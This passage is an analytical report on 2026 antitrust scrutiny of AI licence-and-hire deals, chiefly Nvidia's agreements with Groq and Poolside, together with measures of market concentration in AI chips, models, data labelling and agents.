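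O'Melveny suggests that buyers may want to approach the NDRC before closing, even if they doubt it has jurisdiction. Chambers advises making important approvals a condition of the deal. If Meta had done this, it could have walked away without separating Manus from its own business. But it would have had to wait, and Zuckerberg wanted to finish within days.

A different type of deal might not avoid China's rules. China's definition of control includes influence over a company's staff or technology, so a large non-voting stake combined with hiring could still count as control. A licence-and-hire deal might avoid the investment rules if the buyer takes no stake, but a licence to a foreign company can be an export of technology, which China regulates separately.

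Leaving China has also become harder for companies. Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* reports that new rules took effect on 1 July 2026, with security reviews that cover the whole life of an investment abroad, including its sale. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* reports that securities regulators were discouraging Chinese companies from listing abroad through foreign parent companies.

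Founders can still raise money in China, as Manus did, and its $4 billion valuation shows that a blocked sale need not ruin a company. But Manus was growing very fast and had investors ready to buy it back. A start-up with weak sales might need a foreign buyer to survive, and would have much less chance of finding such investors. Some founders may decide to start their companies abroad and write none of their code in China, though it is unclear from the order whether even that would be enough.

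## 2026: American regulators investigate while the deals continue

China ordered Meta to give up Manus four months after the purchase. American regulators spent 2026 studying licence-and-hire deals, but by early December they had neither challenged one in court nor changed the filing rules to cover them. In August, Nvidia was already under investigation over its Groq deal when it agreed to pay Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, $6 billion on similar terms.

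### From warnings to an inquiry

On 15 January, three weeks after the Groq announcement, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in California that the agency can examine a team hire even if nobody has filed a notice. He warned companies against "creative deal structures", according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to check whether companies were using acquihires to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026).

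Ferguson said that no single test could show when a team hire becomes a purchase of assets, and that the FTC might issue guidance, according to *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, an account of the interview by the law firm Mintz. *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), a memo from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to check whether a deal needed a filing, whatever its structure, and in some cases to prepare to defend the deal.

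On 4 February three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about Groq and five other deals. They asked the agencies to investigate and to "block or reverse" any that broke antitrust law, according to the American Action Forum. On 19 March Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to ask why Nvidia had not bought Groq, what share of Groq's workforce it had hired, and whether other companies could still license the chip designs (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

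Officials were using stronger language by then. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called acquihires a "red flag", according to *Acquihires and Antitrust*, a sceptical reply from the law-and-economics centre ICLE. On 26 March the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

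This position is awkward for the FTC because its own office for Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) merger notifications has long advised that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset. A company that relied on that advice and did not file can fairly say it followed the FTC's reading of the law.

The day before, the agencies had begun to consider changing that reading. The FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) said they were seeing more unreported deals that leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies asked whether the HSR rules adequately cover acquihires and licences, and gave the public until 26 May to answer. Nvidia could cite the request in its defence, since the agencies would have less reason to change the rules if the existing ones clearly applied.

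In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed. Its staff can then ask for information and decide whether a deal resembles a merger. He also said that companies no longer needed to structure deals this way, because under the Trump administration the FTC would not delay a lawful deal. He was still studying whether the agency's legal tools were adequate.

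A drug-industry case shows what the FTC can do when it learns of a deal in time. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk proposed to pay $6 billion up front for convertible shares in Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs, and to file for clearance only afterwards. HSF Kramer recounts that the FTC wrote to both companies' lawyers while the offer was still open, objecting to the late filing. Pfizer, which already had clearance for its own offer, bought Metsera instead. Novo Nordisk's offer was public, but the parties to a licence-and-hire deal can keep their deal secret until they sign.

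On 9 September the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny of the Groq deal. The department had opened the inquiry soon after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Wallstreetcn's summary of the same report adds that officials had reached no conclusion and might find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

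The agencies made two changes to how they handle ordinary mergers, neither of which requires companies to report team hires. The Justice Department introduced a new model agreement on the timing of reviews, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*, and the FTC decided to challenge mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

### The case against Nvidia

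To use the rule against avoidance, the Justice Department would have to show that Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid filing and in substance acquired assets worth more than the HSR threshold.

Nvidia got most of what it would have wanted from buying Groq's chip business. It can use the designs, and it employs Groq's founder, president and core engineers. Huang told Nvidia's staff that the company planned to integrate Groq's processors into its own systems, and it has since done so.

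The harder step is to show that designs under a non-exclusive licence, together with newly hired engineers, count as acquired assets. In support, Fridman points out that the agencies deal with intangible assets when they order merging companies to sell off a business, and that they already treat some intellectual-property licences as acquisitions. Fridman also cites foreign authorities that have found that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, as the British regulator did with Inflection.

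Groq also became less able to compete. The senators cite a Reuters report that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips for some work until the Nvidia deal "shut down" its talks with Groq. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, four times its original order from Cerebras. The report is good evidence that Groq lost a chance at an important customer, but not that it lost an order of that size. Groq had only 54 megawatts of capacity in August, less than 2% of what OpenAI is getting from Nvidia.

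The loss of a small competitor matters more when the buyer is dominant. The senators put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90%. A share that large would help the government in a case under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, but whether Nvidia should have filed doesn't depend on market share.

### Nvidia's defence

An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. Stanciuc points out that this defends the deal's result but doesn't explain its structure. Stanciuc gives a more direct answer: the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists, its former engineers may change employers again, and Nvidia did not gain control of the company.

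The lack of control shows that Nvidia did not take over Groq as a company, but Nvidia could still have acquired Groq's most important assets. The HSR Act also covers purchases of assets, and a company can buy a factory without controlling the seller.

HSF Kramer bases a stronger defence on how the agencies have used the avoidance rule. In the late 1980s, investors who wanted a large stake in a company had to make a filing that would alert it. To keep their plans secret, some had a bank buy part of the stake and agree to sell them the shares later. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent. Donald Trump, then a property developer, paid $750,000 to settle one such case in 1988.

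In another case, the British construction company Beazer used a partnership with two financial institutions to buy shares in the American company Koppers without a filing. It later took over its partners' shares and paid $760,000 to settle in 1992. Canon used a similar temporary arrangement in 2016 for its purchase from Toshiba. Nvidia's deal with Groq has no temporary owner.

These cases are an imperfect guide because the buyers all eventually received the shares. A company that never intends to file does not need a temporary owner, but the rule covers avoiding a filing as well as delaying one. HSF Kramer's better argument is that companies may lawfully arrange a smaller deal. A buyer can agree to a price just below the threshold specifically to avoid filing, as long as it pays no more than that. Nvidia could similarly argue that it took less than it would have got by buying Groq and left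 the rest with the company.

How convincing this is depends on the value of the rest, which the August valuation put at about $2.5 billion, compared with about $17 billion for the licence. By that measure, about seven-eighths of the value went to Nvidia's side of the deal.

The engineers can join a competitor at any time, but those who leave early forfeit their restricted Nvidia shares. In principle, a competitor could rebuild the team by hiring them and asking Groq for a licence, though it would have to match those shares and pay for the licence.

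### Evidence and remedies

The dispute over avoidance will probably depend on Nvidia's internal documents. After the Canon case, FTC staff said the rule does not apply if a structure brings a benefit unrelated to filing, such as a tax saving, and avoids the filing only incidentally. Nvidia can cite a large tax saving, and it also did not take on Groq's liabilities. But it could have had much the same benefits by buying Groq's chip-design assets outright, which would have required a filing. The licence's clearer advantage over such a purchase was speed.

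The most useful documents would therefore show whether Nvidia considered buying the assets and why it chose not to. A message from an executive who did not want to wait a year for approval would help the government, while evidence that Groq's board insisted on keeping its patents for the cloud business would help Nvidia.

A case under Section 7 would need evidence about the market. Other chip companies could say whether they had considered a Groq licence since December and lost interest because the engineers had gone. Groq's earlier plans would show whether it had the money and customers to develop another generation of chips alone. Ferguson told MLex that he was ready to act on documents showing that a company had bought a rival to eliminate it. He doubted that this was common among developers of language models because they compete so strongly. The market for chips that run models is separate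 and has fewer suppliers.

If the government wins only on the missing filing, the penalty will be small for Nvidia. At the maximum daily rate, it would have reached about $18 million by early December 2026, or roughly 80 minutes of Nvidia's profit at its average rate for the fiscal year of the deal. A ruling or settlement would have a larger effect on later buyers, who would have to file and wait.

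The Justice Department would probably not require Nvidia to undo the deal, according to Reuters. It would be difficult to send engineers back to an old employer, Nvidia is already selling a product based on the technology, and Groq would have to return money that it has mostly passed on to shareholders. If a court found harm to competition, it might do better to order Nvidia to license its improved designs to competitors, or to let the engineers leave without losing their shares. Competitors could then try to rebuild what Groq had been, though they would start at least a year late.

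### Nvidia and Poolside

On 21 August 2026 news came out that Nvidia would pay Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence, offer jobs to 109 of its staff and invest $1 billion in the company. The terms come from Poolside's letter to its investors, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Poolside's three founders are staying, and the company wrote that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

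Nvidia licensed the Model Factory, the software that Poolside used to build its models. Poolside had hoped to compete with the leading developers but could not pay for enough computing. At the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, but it missed the deadline and lost the cluster. It told investors in a letter that the next year's leading models would need clusters more than ten times as large.

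Nvidia seems to have wanted nearly the whole technical team. In July Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers had worked on its model. The licence fee comes to $55 million for each of the 109 people, close to the $60 million average for Google's recruits from Windsurf. Nvidia has not explained why the software is worth $6 billion, three times the amount Poolside had tried and failed to raise eight months earlier. Poolside plans to distribute the fee to its investors by the end of 2027. Nvidia may get some of it back because it had already invested in Poolside.

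Nvidia's deal with Poolside probably did less harm to competition than its deal with Groq. Poolside had already dropped out of the race to build the most advanced models, though it still competed to some extent with Nvidia, its supplier, which develops its own open models, called Nemotron. Groq was well funded and had a chip that did something Nvidia's could not. A rule that treats all licence-and-hire deals alike would not account for this difference, which supports Ferguson's view that regulators have to judge them individually.

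Scrutiny does not seem to have changed the basic structure of these deals. As in the Groq deal, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence, most of the money goes to shareholders, and the start-up continues as a separate company. The main difference is that the founders stayed, which makes it harder to call the remaining company a shell. This may have been partly to satisfy regulators, but it also made commercial sense, because the founders had new plans and Nvidia wanted the people who built models.

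Nvidia also became more willing to own part of the start-ups whose technology it licenses. It bought no shares in Groq in December, but in August, with the Justice Department's inquiry under way, it planned to join Groq's new funding round. Nvidia was therefore probably not worried about appearing to control Groq. However, both August deals involved the same buyer, and other companies may have quietly dropped similar plans.

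The $1 billion investment might have needed a filing even though the licence did not. 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, reports that the investment and the licence were separate arrangements, and that the investment valued Poolside at $12 billion, not counting the licence fee. If that valuation also excludes the new money, Nvidia's $1 billion bought about 7.7% of the company. Under HSR, a buyer can skip the filing for up to 10% of a company's voting shares if it buys them solely as an investment. Nvidia would not need this exemption if its shares carried no votes, but otherwise it would have trouble claiming it, because it had just licensed Poolside's main software and was hiring its engineers.

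### Whether to require notice of team hires

Fridman proposes that regulators decide which deals need a filing by looking at the price, the number of people who move, and whether the buyer takes over what the start-up used to do. These factors give different answers for the deals so far:

| Deal | Price | Staff hired or offered jobs | Who continued the start-up's main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Nearly all of 70 | Microsoft, with its own chatbot |
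| Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | About 40 of 250 | Windsurf, then Cognition |
| Nvidia and Groq | $20 billion | About 90%, by one account | Nvidia, in chip design |
| Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | 109, probably most of the technical team | Probably Nvidia, in building models |

Price is the easiest factor to apply, and all four deals were far above the HSR threshold. Counting people works less well, because a rule that applied only when more than half the staff moved would miss Windsurf, which lost its founders and its research team. Regulators also can't be sure who will continue the start-up's work until some time after the deal, which is too late for a filing system.

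In their replies to the agencies, industry groups objected to new reporting duties. Writing for NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, Hedger (2026) describes acquihires in *Comment for the Record* as a way to move a small team out of a struggling start-up and pay its investors something. According to figures he cites, 58% of American founders hope to sell their company, while only 17% hope to list it on the stock market. Investors who expect more trouble selling may put less money into start-ups.

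This describes the older acquihires better than the recent ones. A small team usually sells for less than the filing threshold. Above that threshold, founders who sell the whole company normally have to file already, so a similar duty for licence-and-hire deals would not prevent them from cashing out. Hedger also writes that more than 98% of reported deals raise no plausible competition concern. If so, notice would mean little more than a month's wait and some paperwork for most parties. The FTC estimates that the form now in use takes about 37 hours.

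The deals can make start-ups less attractive to workers. Someone who watched what happened at Windsurf might reasonably ask for a higher salary and fewer shares. This problem weakens the claim that leaving the deals alone is always best for start-ups, although requiring companies to notify the government would not solve it.

The objection about workers is more serious. If fifty engineers accepted jobs with a large company and the FTC took ten months to examine the deal, they would have to stay at a start-up whose founders want to leave, or take a worse offer elsewhere. ITIF, a Washington think tank, also argues in its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) that competition for technology workers is so strong that team hires are very unlikely to cause harm.

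A rule could protect workers by applying only when the buyer also pays their old employer, which doesn't happen when people simply change jobs. It could delay the licence and the payment but let the people move at once. Founders might still wait until their investors were sure of the money, and if they didn't, officials would be reviewing a deal after the team had left. Another option is to require a short notice with no waiting period, which would at least solve the problem Ferguson described, that the FTC may learn about a deal only after it closes.

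ITIF sees little need for advance notice because the agencies can sue afterwards. It also says these deals are not generally hard to undo, though the Groq case suggests otherwise. CCIA (2026), an industry group for computer and communications companies, acknowledged a need for clearer rules on these deals.

The FTC may also lack the power to make such a rule. ITIF points out that the HSR Act covers securities and assets, and argues that acquihires transfer only labour. That is hard to accept for Groq, since most of Nvidia's money went to the company for a licence, but it is a better argument against a rule that counts hires alone. A court could also strike down any rule. The federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's longer notification form because the agency had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs. Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute,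 as it did with the Clayton Act in 1950.

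## Late 2026: how concentrated the AI industry has become

By late 2026 Nvidia sold about 90% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. No company had a comparable share of the markets for frontier models (the most capable ones), data labelling or AI agents. Customers in those three markets could also change suppliers more easily than Nvidia's customers could, and several of the leading companies were only a few years old.

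### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. If three companies have 90%, 7% and 3% of a market, the index is 8,100 + 49 + 9, or 8,158. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten companies of equal size score 1,000.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and officials presume that a merger there is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares. If a company with 90% of the market buys one with 0.5%, the increase is 2 × 90 × 0.5, or 90 points. Because that is below the threshold, the agencies can still sue, but they have to prove harm without the presumption.

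Nvidia's purchase of Groq's technology would probably have fallen below the 100-point line. Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion that fiscal year, mostly from data centres. Half a percent of a market that size is more than $1 billion a year, and Groq probably sold much less. Defining the market more narrowly would not have helped the government either. Groq and Cerebras would have had large shares of a market for very fast inference, but Nvidia had hardly any sales there, so multiplying its share by Groq's would have given a number close to zero.

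The index is based on current sales, so it doesn't capture what a start-up might sell later. Suppose a start-up with almost no sales has a one-in-ten chance of taking 30 percentage points of market share from the company with 90%. If it succeeds, the index falls by 3,600 points, from 8,158 to 4,558, so the expected fall is 360 points. If the leader buys the start-up now, that chance disappears, but the index barely changes. Nobody knows the real odds, and most start-ups fail. At odds of one in a hundred, the expected fall is only 36 points.

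Buying a supplier doesn't change the index. Meta sold no data labelling, so buying a stake in Scale AI changed no market shares, even though Scale then lost much of its business with Meta's competitors.

### Chips

Estimates of Nvidia's share vary with what people count. Huxiu put it at about 90% of AI accelerators in August 2026. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counted 108 companies that make AI processors and put one of them at 95% of the market. But Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

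Most of the difference probably comes from chips that companies make for their own use. Google installs many of its TPUs in its own data centres, where they add to the world's computing power but not to chip sales. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that these TPUs gave Google more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Few chip designers publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's unit sales from their revenue.

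We can work out the index's possible range without knowing the other companies' shares. The index is lowest if many tiny companies share the rest of the market and highest if a single competitor has all of it.

| Market | Nvidia's share | Lowest possible HHI | Highest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators sold | 90% | 8,100 | 8,200 |
| All AI computing power | 60% | 3,600 | 5,200 |

Both markets are far above the 1,800 threshold. The first is the better guide for companies that want to own their chips, and the second for companies happy to rent, since they can rent Google's TPUs as easily as Nvidia's GPUs. The distinction is becoming less important because Google and Amazon have started selling their own chips to outside customers.

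Neither figure is a share of inference. Data centres use the same GPUs for training and for running models, and their owners rarely disclose the split. Chen (2026) reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending further into inference (*Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*). Any precise share would be little better than a guess.

Nvidia has many competitors. According to Huxiu, about 150 companies are designing AI chips, and AMD more than doubled its data-centre revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. But Nvidia earned $89.0 billion from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, up 117%, so AMD was not clearly catching up. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November that smaller rivals had begun to win customers before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive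 that month.

Switching chips is hard mainly because of software. Since 2007 programmers have written code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and they have to adapt and retest it before it runs well on another company's chip. Anthropic spends billions on computing, so it can pay a team to do this for TPUs, but a start-up with ten engineers usually can't spare anyone for the work.

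Nvidia's prices also show little sign of pressure. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products in the quarter to October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Huxiu put this margin about 20 percentage points above the nearest competitor's. Nvidia expected the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, which could be a first effect of competition or the cost of introducing a new product.

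The buyers are concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Large buyers can bargain, and most of these five are designing their own chips. Tunguz (2026) calculates in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter. If they moved 25% of those purchases to their own chips, Nvidia would lose about $15 billion a quarter, more than twice AMD's data-centre revenue.

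### Frontier models

Models can't be counted in units the way chips can, so a developer's share depends on whether one counts users, revenue or computing power. Among consumers, ChatGPT received most of the UK visits to chatbots in the CMA's 2024 data. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,770, which indicates a highly concentrated market but is about a third of the figure for accelerators.

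Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and based its estimate partly on a survey, so the ranking deserves some caution. The change in market share is more informative than the ranking. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had 50% of this market in 2023 and lost almost half of that share in two years. Businesses can often switch by sending their requests to a different supplier and checking that the answers are still good enough, and many use several models at once.

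New companies also keep entering. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia named the leading models that run on its chips. They come from 13 developers, five with closed models and eight with open ones, which anyone can download and run. One of the eight is Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati and other former OpenAI staff started in early 2025. Former OpenAI staff also founded Anthropic in 2021. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make the list long, but the models exist and customers can use them. Five of the eight open developers are Chinese, so some Western companies may be unwilling to rely on them.

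Entry is still expensive, as Poolside found. A large developer can also hire away a new laboratory's founders, as Meta did with a co-founder of Thinking Machines. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power, which it puts at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch thinks Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share in the next few years.

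The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 dropped from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. In early 2026 Nvidia reported that companies hosting open models on its latest chips had cut costs by up to ten times, though that is a supplier's best case. Better chips and methods explain much of the decline, but without competition between developers, customers might not have received the savings. Nvidia, which faces weaker competition in chips, has improved its products every year and kept its margin.

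### Data labelling and agents

No authority publishes market shares for data labelling. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had more than $1 billion of revenue in 2024, compared with $870 million at Scale, so Scale was probably not the largest supplier even before Meta invested. Customers can switch suppliers within weeks, as Google showed. The market's definition is also uncertain because AI developers do some labelling themselves and use models to grade other models. Counting that work would reduce every outside supplier's share.

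Labelling companies have more reason to worry about concentration among their customers, because a few AI developers buy much of the expert work. A labelling company that loses one of these customers may have to cut jobs.

Agents are even harder to measure, because a programmer choosing a coding agent is not in the same market as an office worker who wants help with spreadsheets. The available figures also can't be added together. Cognition had annualized revenue of more than $1.4 billion in December 2026 and Manus had about $450 million in June, but Meta reports users instead, with more than 10 million for Muse. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the main coding agents.

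Meta launched a coding agent, Muse Code, in August 2026 and bought the start-up Conductor in November. Conductor's app let engineers use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others side by side (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Conductor closed its cloud service on 20 November and planned to update its desktop app only until early 2027. On the same day as the Meta deal, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and managing code.

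Programmers can still find similar tools, such as Cognition's Devin Desktop. But tools like Conductor make it easy to try a competitor's agent on the same task, so losing several of these tools could make it harder to switch agents, even if the number of agents stayed the same.

### Products dropped after a purchase

The best-known evidence that companies buy products in order to drop them comes from medicine. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They called a purchase overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. They compared these with purchases by drug companies that had no such product. Both groups of projects had new owners, so the general disruption of a takeover could not explain a difference between them.

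Buyers with an overlapping drug were 23.4% less likely than other buyers to continue developing the drug they had bought. The effect was stronger if the buyer faced little competition or its own patent had many years left, which is when a new drug would have reduced its profits the most. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions, purchases made to stop a future competitor. Overlapping purchases were also unusually common just below the price at which companies had to notify the US government.

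A buyer might drop a project for a better reason, such as wanting its scientists for other work, but Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22% of the inventors at acquired companies later worked for the buyer. The AI deals of 2025 look very different, because the buyers wanted the people and most of the important ones joined them.

The 5% to 7% estimate therefore should not be applied to AI. A drug project has a patent, a defined target and a public record of trials, so researchers can see when it stops. AI companies rebuild their products every few months and seldom announce that they have given up an idea. Nvidia also brought Groq's design to market within a year. The study is more useful for choosing which deals to examine, namely those where the buyer has a strong position, the products overlap and nobody had to report the deal. Nvidia's deal with Groq meets at least the first and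 last conditions. The second is less clear, because Nvidia's GPUs overlapped with Groq's chips for inference but were not close substitutes for customers who wanted the fastest answers.

Meta's purchase of Conductor is probably an ordinary acquihire, because the whole team moved to Meta and is working on a replacement. It does look more like the drug cases in one respect, since Meta has its own coding agent and is closing a product that helped customers use rival ones.

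### Whether purchases discourage new start-ups

Large companies can also affect start-ups that they never buy. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) looked at nine large purchases of software companies by Google and Facebook. In the three years after each purchase, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% relative to the rest of the software industry. The paper suggests that early users don't bother with a new app if they expect a big platform to buy it and add its features anyway. Losing those users makes the start-up worth less, which discourages investors.

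Prado and Bauer (2022) reached the opposite result in *Big Tech Platform Acquisitions of Start-ups and Venture Capital Funding for Innovation*. Using data on 392 acquisitions and more than 32,000 venture deals from 2010 to 2020, they found that funding in the same line of business as the acquired start-up rose after a purchase in the United States and Europe, though the effect faded after several quarters. A purchase shows investors that they can sell start-ups of that kind at a good price.

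The two results may both be right. Nine very large purchases by two social and search platforms are a small and unusual sample, and most of the 392 were much smaller. For AI chips, the second mechanism seems stronger so far. Investors who bought into Groq in September 2025 almost tripled their money in three months, which is a strong reason to fund the next designer of inference chips. Cerebras went public a few months later, so investors had a way to get paid other than a sale to Nvidia.

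But more start-ups do not necessarily mean more competition. If founders design a chip mainly so that Nvidia will buy it, Nvidia gets new ideas, but customers may never get a second supplier. It is too early to tell whether this is happening, because a chip takes years to develop and the Groq deal is only a year old.

### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia has put much more money into shares of other companies than into licence-and-hire deals. Nvidia (2026) reported stakes worth $95.6 billion at the end of July, more than five times what it agreed to pay for Groq's licence.

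| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in private companies | $22.3 billion | $47.9 billion |
| Stakes in public companies | $17.7 billion | $47.7 billion |
| Total | $40.0 billion | $95.6 billion |

A year earlier the private stakes had been worth only $3.8 billion. Rising prices explain some of the increase, and several companies moved from the first row to the second when they went public. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia spent the $58.1 billion between late January and late October, nearly 12 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the previous fiscal year, but that figure probably includes ordinary bonds. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) listed $17.5 billion for private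 companies and funds that year, including developers "that purchase our products directly" or through cloud companies. Its investments include OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics call Nvidia's investments in AI developers circular financing, because part of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia's margin is 75%, the hardware costs $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia then gets $10 billion of shares for $2.5 billion, provided it couldn't have sold the hardware to anyone else. A competitor with a 55% margin would have to spend $4.5 billion to make the same offer, and few could afford it.

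In 2026, however, other customers would have paid cash for every GPU that went to a company Nvidia had invested in. Nvidia told investors in August that it expected a shortage of parts to limit its growth to about 70%, when its customers' forecasts implied that it could double. For now, the investments probably affect which companies get to build large data centres more than they raise Nvidia's total sales, though that would change if demand fell.

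Nvidia also guarantees other companies' payments. The largest guarantee covers a planned data centre in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease and fill with Nvidia's equipment. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia has to cover up to $105 billion. Nvidia, quoted by Jon Peddie Research, says the guarantee takes effect in phases, the first expected in its 2029 fiscal year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its lease. Nvidia estimates that each generation of hardware at the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. A competitor for that order would need good chips and a balance sheet strong enough for lenders to accept a similar guarantee.

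The financing may increase competition among cloud companies while making the chip market more concentrated. Nvidia had $32 billion of future commitments to neoclouds, smaller companies that buy its chips and rent them out. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, notes that neoclouds and AI developers bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, and says they build no competing chips. Nvidia therefore has a reason to keep them in business as an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said she expected customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies to make up about half of the data-centre business (Fortune, 2026).

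Nvidia has stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, but both also have deals with competing chip suppliers, Anthropic for Google's TPUs and OpenAI with Cerebras. A smaller company would find it harder to ignore an investor that also decides when it gets its chips, but the filings describe no condition against buying from competitors.

The investments also expose Nvidia to losses. Its gains on shares fell from $15.9 billion in the quarter to April to $7.8 billion in the next quarter and $1.8 billion in the one after. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, called the company "double exposed", because a slump in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its customers' shares.

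In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open models, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Hugging Face sells no chips, so the purchase won't change the HHI for chips. But Nvidia warned in its annual report that open models could reduce demand for its products if people ran them on competitors' hardware. As the owner of Hugging Face, Nvidia could make its own chips the easiest choice for anyone who downloads a model. Developers can copy the files to another site, but they would have to persuade their users to move too. Nvidia is buying the whole company, which investors valued at $4.5 billion in 2023, so the deal should get an ordinary merger review, unlike the Groq licence.

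### What the 2025 deals changed

Nvidia would almost certainly have dominated AI chips without Groq. Its revenue grew 65% in the fiscal year that ended a month after the deal, and it didn't ship products based on Groq's technology until the summer of 2026. CUDA, early orders for scarce manufacturing capacity and a new product every year explain its position much better than the deal does. By the time Nvidia and Groq signed, the five largest owners of computing power had also raised their combined share to 71% by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

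The cost of computing was also a problem before most of the licence-and-hire deals. Inflection, Adept and Poolside gave up on frontier models because they could not raise enough money, and then accepted an offer. If regulators had stopped those deals, the three start-ups would still have needed the money, and might have found another investor, merged with each other or closed.

The Groq deal removed one of the two best-known independent suppliers of very fast inference chips. Groq might have failed anyway, but it had recently raised money and had a new chip almost ready, so it probably could have kept trying for at least one more chip generation. The loss of that chance is the clearest harm to competition from any of the 2025 deals, though its size depends on how likely Groq was to succeed.

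Some of the deals increased competition. The team that Alexandr Wang built after the Scale deal made Meta a serious competitor in models again. Cognition used Windsurf's customers and editor to become one of the largest independent sellers of coding agents. Google's hiring of Windsurf's founders left the market with one fewer independent company for three days, or somewhat longer if Windsurf and Cognition would both have done well separately. In data labelling, Meta's deal with Scale moved work from one large supplier to several smaller ones, which lowered concentration, though neither company intended this.
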